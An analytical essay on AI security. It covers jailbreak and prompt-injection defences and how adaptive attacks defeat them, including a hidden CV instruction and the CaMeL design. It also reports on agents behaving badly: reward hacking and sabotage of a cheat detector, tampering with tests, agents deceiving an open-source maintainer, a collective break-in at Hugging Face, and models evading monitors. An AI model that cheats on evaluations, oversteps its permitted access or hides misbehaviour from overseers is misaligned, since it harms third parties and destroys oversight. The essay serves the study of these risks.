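In a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed an adversarial example, which is a slightly altered input that fools a learned model. A classifier correctly labelled a photograph as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, the classifier labelled it as guacamole with 99% confidence.

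Anyone with a copy of the model can easily find such changes. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error on a fixed set of pictures, and an attacker can use the same mathematics to adjust a picture so that the error grows while the weights stay fixed. This surprised Carlini because no similar procedure finds the bugs in an ordinary program. Having such a procedure should also make defences easy to check, and he says he can tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers works.

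Even so, researchers kept publishing defences that failed. Carlini's example was a defence published that year at one of the top security conferences. The classifier labelled 92% of ordinary test pictures correctly. An attack should lower that accuracy, but when Carlini ran the one that came with the code, accuracy rose to 100% on the pictures he tried. He changed one character in the attack's code so that it pushed the pictures in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The defence had looked strong only because its authors had tested it with a faulty attack.

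The best work has done better, but progress has slowed. RobustBench, the standard public ranking, measures the share of small pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under strong automatic attacks. Results were improving steadily in 2020 but then levelled off. Had that trend continued in a straight line, they would have reached about 90% by the time of Carlini's talk. By 2024 researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on this task, which a five-year-old can do. That year Amini and colleagues reported a record of about 75%, up from about 74%, against an attacker who could change each colour value by only about 3% of its range.

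Carlini concedes that the researchers may have made the problem too hard by assuming an attacker who has complete access to the model and can change any pixel. Text may also be easier to defend, because an attacker can change a prompt in far fewer ways than a picture with a million continuously adjustable numbers. But he thinks defences for language models are much harder to check, because a picture has one correct label, while nobody has a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise.

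### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers soon repeated the mistake of testing defences with weak attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, researchers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or attack programs that weren't adapted to the defence.

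Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. They used software that tried many variations and learned from the results, and they also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed against over 90% of the adapted attacks:

| How the defence works | Example | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions that mark which text to trust | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
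| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Uses a second model to filter out suspicious text | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is best, but they do show how misleading the old tests were. In those tests, a fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Combining several filters didn't stop the adapted attacks either.

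On a selection of these problems, the software succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100% of the time. The human figure is for all the participants together, so, as with Pwn2Own, it is weak evidence of how well a typical attacker would do.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all. A filter that fails this test may still be worth having, since it can block attackers who make little effort.

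### From ten minutes to seven hours

Defenses have improved mainly by making attacks take more effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes tests in which the institute's staff posed as attackers. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, and found one in every system they tested. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack for another model released six months later.

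The second model therefore required about forty times as much work. But this compares only two models, on requests for help with misusing biology, which companies defend more heavily than almost anything else. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's team, mentions a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Seven hours is also far less than the median of 22 days that RAND's exploit writers needed.

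The Institute compared models' resistance to attack with their scores on a difficult science test, and differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. Some people had hoped that more intelligent models would see through attempts to trick them. Davies attributes most of the progress to companies' spending on extra training and on separate monitors that watch for harmful conversations. He expects attacks to become more sophisticated too, because his team has found better ones each time the defenders improved.

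By July 2026 the differences between companies were very large. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. They built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random and another 500 with an expert's guidance. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

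| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attempts | Among 500 expert-guided attempts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The results for the two weaker models support premise 6 and suggest it may be too mild. About one random combination in 16 worked on Grok 4.5, while randomly searching a well-tested program's inputs would almost never produce a working exploit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that attackers can move to the weakest model, and that every weakness the team found has a defence that other companies already use.

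The zeros are harder to interpret. The techniques could be combined in more than 100 million ways. If 0.3% of those combinations, or about 300,000, were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time, so the random test alone can't rule out that many. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, the kind that defeated most of the 12 published defences.

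Other people have broken both models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its release, because of a jailbreak related to cybersecurity. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the restrictions ended at the start of July, after the problem had been dealt with. Fable 5 had therefore been through at least one round of attack and repair by the time of FAR.AI's results in mid-July.

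OpenAI says its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The record of the 12 defences is a good reason to wait for outsiders to attack the model before accepting this claim.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Some of the most detailed figures on a defence in commercial use come from Anthropic, which protects its models with separate programs called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic wrote rules in ordinary language about what a model may help with, such as college chemistry homework, and what it may not, such as making chemical weapons. It used the rules to generate examples, then trained the classifiers on those examples to recognise and block harmful requests and answers.

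In Anthropic's tests, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It required 23.7% more computation and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. When Anthropic offered bounties to anyone who could break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak.

Further testing revealed attacks in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful alone. Anthropic therefore built a second version that examines the two together. To save money, a check of the model's internal activations screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. This version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses about one harmless request in 2,000.

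In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the second version, testers made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that human attackers had one complete success against the first version in more than 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,700 hours would pass without a success about 63% of the time (e^(−1700/3700)), so the lack of a universal jailbreak is only weak evidence that the second version is better. A stronger sign of progress is that reading requests and answers together more than halved the number of successful attacks by human testers.

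The Institute announced in February 2026 that it had beaten the classifiers with an automated attack, apparently the first to succeed. The attack took months to develop and relied on a huge number of attempts. The Institute recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately. This applies Barak's argument for detection, since an account that triggers thousands of warnings is easy to notice.

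A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Some of the jailbreaks Anthropic studied reduced the model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as little as 32%. Others reduced it less, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

### Do jailbreaks reveal a model's aims?

None of these attacks shows that a model has harmful aims of its own. In each case a person wanted the harmful answer and worked to get it. If seven hours of expert pressure get a model to explain how to make a weapon, its failure to refuse is dangerous, but the model may have no tendency to bring up weapons with anyone else.

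Strong resistance to jailbreaks isn't evidence of good aims either, because much of it comes from software outside the model. The AI Safety Newsletter describes Claude Mythos as the version of Fable 5 without safeguards, so FAR.AI's zero for Fable 5 mostly measures Anthropic's safeguards around the model. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found it much easier to get past models' own refusals than past the classifiers. A company could put the same classifiers around a badly misaligned model, and outsiders would find it just as hard to jailbreak.

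The experiments show that nobody has yet built a general-purpose model that behaves well on every input, even when its makers try hard. So premises 1 to 3, which were about software, also seem to hold for learned models. Carlini argues that surviving a determined attacker would rule out accidents, but that is no reassurance until a model can do it. A human attacker started every search in these experiments, so they can't settle whether anything else will search for the same failures, as MIRI expects and Pope doubts.

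### Repeating the patching cycle

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) likens defending models against jailbreaks to patching memory flaws, which programmers did for decades. A company trains its model to refuse a particular jailbreak, attackers find a similar one, and the company trains the model again. One simple phrase that made OpenAI's models disregard their instructions worked for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024.

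Williams-King and colleagues think the cycle favours attackers because creating a new jailbreak takes far less effort than creating a new defence. Developers also add most safety training after a model has learned from an enormous amount of text, and that training can't cover everything the model can respond to. The researchers compare this to the internet's routing system, which wasn't designed for security and which engineers have struggled to secure since. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defences.

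The position paper reports no experiment of its own, but later results allow a partial check of its prediction. FAR.AI's comparison of two versions of Grok fits the prediction well. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many as the older one in the other four areas. Anthropic's experience fits less well. The company changed the design of its second system to deal with a whole group of attacks, and although attackers still succeed, breaking the best-defended models now takes much more work.

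Companies have also begun to copy the way security teams manage flaws. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The ratings will help companies decide what to fix first, but they won't reduce the number of jailbreaks by themselves.

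Williams-King and colleagues recommend formal methods and much higher engineering standards where one failure could be catastrophic. They cite NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program and reduced its bugs to about four, or 0.01 per thousand lines. At the rate they give for ordinary professional code, the program would have had 6,000 to 20,000 bugs. AI companies have far more money than that, but they have no complete specification to check their systems against.

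### Why prompt injection is harder to cure than SQL injection

In prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party. Suppose a company asks a language model to judge whether job applicants meet its requirements, and one applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application. The model may follow that instruction instead of assessing it as part of the CV.

Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, where a database treats a customer's text as part of a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that the resemblance is dangerous in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He noticed that many experienced security professionals assumed the two problems had similar solutions.

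Programmers can send a database its commands and data separately, but a language model receives the company's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to give such text less authority, but the model still has to interpret the marks and can get them wrong. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

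David C expects lists of forbidden phrases to fail, as the filters of elspood's developers did, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for the outsider. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C thinks a language model will always be open to such tricks, so programmers should limit what a tricked model can do.

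One simple rule David C mentions is that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. A model reading email from strangers then couldn't delete files, because the strangers aren't allowed to delete them. The rule works however clever the hidden instructions are, but it stops the model from doing many of the things that make an assistant useful. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model.

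### CaMeL's attempt to remove the class

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a system designed to keep more of that usefulness. CaMeL restores the division between commands and data using ordinary software around the models.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the total in a supplier's latest invoice and enter it in a spreadsheet. CaMeL handles the request in three stages:

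1. A first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the total and puts it in the spreadsheet.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the total. It has no access to any tools, so it can't send messages or change files.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. Before each action it checks a set of rules, which might, for instance, forbid sending a private document to an address that came from a stranger's email.

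If the supplier has hidden an instruction to forward all the user's mail, it may fool the second model completely, but that model can't add a step to the program. The first model never receives the instruction. This defence closely resembles the placeholder that prevents SQL injection, and it doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks such as handling email and making payments. With its security guarantee in place, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by a system without the defence. That is a small loss for a security guarantee, but users may still be tempted to switch the protection off if their assistant fails at nearly a quarter of its tasks.

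Some tasks fit the design badly. If a user says "do whatever Anna asks in her email", the first model can't write the whole program without knowing what Anna wants, and letting her email determine the steps brings back the original problem. Someone also has to write the rules. If the software asks users to approve too many actions, they may stop reading the requests.

The supplier can also lie about the total. CaMeL would enter the false figure in the spreadsheet, because the email was allowed to supply that figure. The helicopter's camera software posed the same problem.

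Developers can defend against prompt injection by separating the user's request from text written by strangers. Jailbreaks have no similar fix, because the user's request is itself the attack. CaMeL also relies on the first model to write a program that faithfully carries out the user's request. If training had given that model aims of its own, the program could include a harmful step from the start, and only CaMeL's rules about information flow could block it.

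## Evidence of models misbehaving when nobody attacks them

In the experiments on jailbreaks and prompt injection, a person set out to make the model misbehave, but Pope's objection concerns how models behave without an attacker. If he is right, they should seldom do anything seriously harmful when given an ordinary task. By 2026 researchers could check this, because companies were letting models work as agents for hours or days, with tools and sometimes internet access.

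A model can behave badly in such a test for several reasons, and most real cases involve more than one. If the model has a hostile aim, we'd expect it to cause harm that doesn't help with its task. If it is only optimizing for a high score, it should stop causing harm once that no longer raises its score. If the testers set an impossible task by mistake, most of the bad behaviour should disappear when they fix the task.

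### Cheating in training and in tests

Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task, as when a model tampers with the tests for its own code. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately let a model do this for *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025). They gave a pre-trained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew a model could cheat on.

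At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the program 12% of the time. Models trained on insecure code had also begun to misbehave in other ways, but people had supplied the bad answers in that training, whereas this model produced its own and the scoring rewarded them.

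When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated on nearly every task, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Permission seems to have changed what the model learned from the same act, much as it did when users asked for insecure code to use in teaching.

Weakening a cheat detector did not raise the model's score, so this case comes closer than the others to showing a hostile aim. It is also the most artificial case, since the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks that rewarded them. The result weakens Pope's objection in one respect, because training produced something like an adversary without any attacker, but it also supports the objection, because a small change to the training prevented most of this behavior.

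Released models cheat without this kind of help. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

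| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

The estimate is so uncertain without the attempts because leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

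Most of this behavior looks like an attempt to get a high score, and METR notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. But OpenAI also told METR about incidents that are harder to explain this way, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

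The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it checked for cheating. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests of hacking skill in which models are allowed to attack some systems but not others. When testers asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't assume that the models meant to deceive anyone, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

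More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. MIRI's side would expect better models to find more gaps, and Pope's side would expect misbehaviour to fade, so the result favours neither. AISI concludes that how developers train a model matters a lot, which is closer to Pope's view. However, Pope wrote in 2023 that researchers had made enormous progress on the problem of models gaming their specifications, and three years later this behaviour was spoiling METR's measurements.

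### Unsanctioned actions against real people

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more serious case. In July 2026 AISI ran 122 attempts at a test in which an agent has to find protected data in a simulated network. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. They had also given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents used that access to take 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations:

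| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 17 actions by Mythos 5 were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left in public, so the actions aren't 17 independent failures.

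In the worst sequence, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer to accept it, and when someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Mistakes in some prompts were partly responsible, because they led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the task within its limits. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't say how they could use the open internet. The programmer Simon Willison finds the result unsurprising given the set-up. But AISI reports that in some runs agents behaved this way even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so correcting the prompts would probably have prevented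 only some of the behaviour.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't mean. That seems the best description, because the agents were trying to get the data and no instruction told them to leave strangers alone. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Models are supposed to learn rules like this from human text so that developers don't have to write them all down, but here that didn't work reliably.

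It is unclear whether the agent knew the people were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, its deception is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew were real, but the maintainer was in just as much danger either way.

AISI has since run simulations to test for similar behaviour, in this case supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

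By contrast, OpenAI's own testing found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. This result and AISI's could both be right if Astra has learned to respect the kind of limits OpenAI tested but not those in AISI's simulations.

MIRI's side expects that a habit developers have trained away will return in a form the checks miss. This pair of results looks a little like that, but it is only one pair of tests, and nobody has shown that the training that fixed one problem caused or hid the other.

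### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case also happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The agents were instructed to use only that flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without access to the public internet. It had switched off the classifiers that block hacking in its products and left out the products' standing instructions and automatic reviewer.

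METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service meant for installing software. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on its servers, obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

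Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)).

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. OpenAI checked only the flags, so the agents could have submitted them and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a second scorer would examine the record of their work and reject any flag obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to defeat that second check.

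METR judges that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers, and OpenAI's report also describes a search for solutions. METR's explanation fits the agents' reasoning better, because many were already confident that their task was impossible, which would leave no legitimate solution to steal. The agents put their effort into the grader, like the child in Turner's example who cares more about his mother's verdict than about working hard.

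There is good evidence that the agents had no hostile aim. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune. When the agents tried to alter their records, their target was the automatic scorer, and METR saw no reasoning about deceiving people in the cases it examined.

The agents had found gaps in the enforcement of the rules, not in the rules themselves, which were explicit. METR says the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% joined in, though at least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

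Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a drive for a high score alone doesn't explain. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help their "peers", and OpenAI had trained its models to work together in some settings.

METR's account of the agents' motives could be too generous. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically.

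The investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose, but OpenAI did. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI found that both cheating and probing the computers around a task became more common over the training that led to the incident.

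Pope is right that training doesn't study its developers' defences and adapt to them as an attacker would. That wasn't necessary for the agents to break rules, because training rewarded whatever scored well and the developers had missed some of the ways to score well by breaking rules. Training and the agents' own planning found these ways, so the incident is an example of premise 5 of the alignment argument.

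The number of agents mattered too. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands. If each had a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out, a single agent would almost certainly have failed, but among 10,000 agents about ten would have succeeded, and each could have told the others. Developers who test one agent at a time could easily miss a risk like this.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, adding the software and standing instructions used in its products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, which would be unlikely to stop an agent intent on harm. The result supports Pope's view that developers have a lot of influence over such behaviour, although the figure is OpenAI's own and describes how far the rate *can* fall.

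The alarms had also partly worked. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, which staff traced to an earlier ExploitGym run and allowed to continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded the internal service, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw they had used and resumed testing on 7 July. It did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Barak's argument for detection holds only if somebody understands the alarm and acts on it.

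### How often it happens in ordinary work

Most of these cases come from tests in which developers gave models hard tasks and removed some safeguards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. Like the CVE list, METR's count shows that failures happen but not how often, because nobody records all the tasks that went well.

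The best available rate of misbehaviour comes from OpenAI, which simulated how its models would behave on its internal coding work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket gives the counts in 54,218 tasks as 34 for Astra, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol, or about one per 740. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

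These figures fit Pope's expectation that serious misbehaviour in ordinary use is rare and becomes rarer as models improve. But at a million such tasks a day, Astra's rate would produce about 630 flags. Companies could tolerate that only if they could undo the damage. In its detailed report on Astra's safety tests, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

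METR's reassurance about GPT-5.6 Sol also rested more on the model's limited ability than on its behavior. METR considered limited ability the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control over current models, and expected alignment to matter more as models improved. That barrier is getting lower, at least for hacking. About ten weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

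Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could also be due to misbehaviour that the monitors missed. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replies that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall.

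METR had raised this possibility in June. It found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because a company that notices crude cheating would probably also notice a systematic attempt to gain power. It said it could worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since such a model might have learned to avoid detection.

If we took that reasoning too far, even good behaviour would count as a bad sign, and Pope could fairly complain that no result would ever be reassuring. METR says outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether a model is behaving better or just hiding its misbehaviour better. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.
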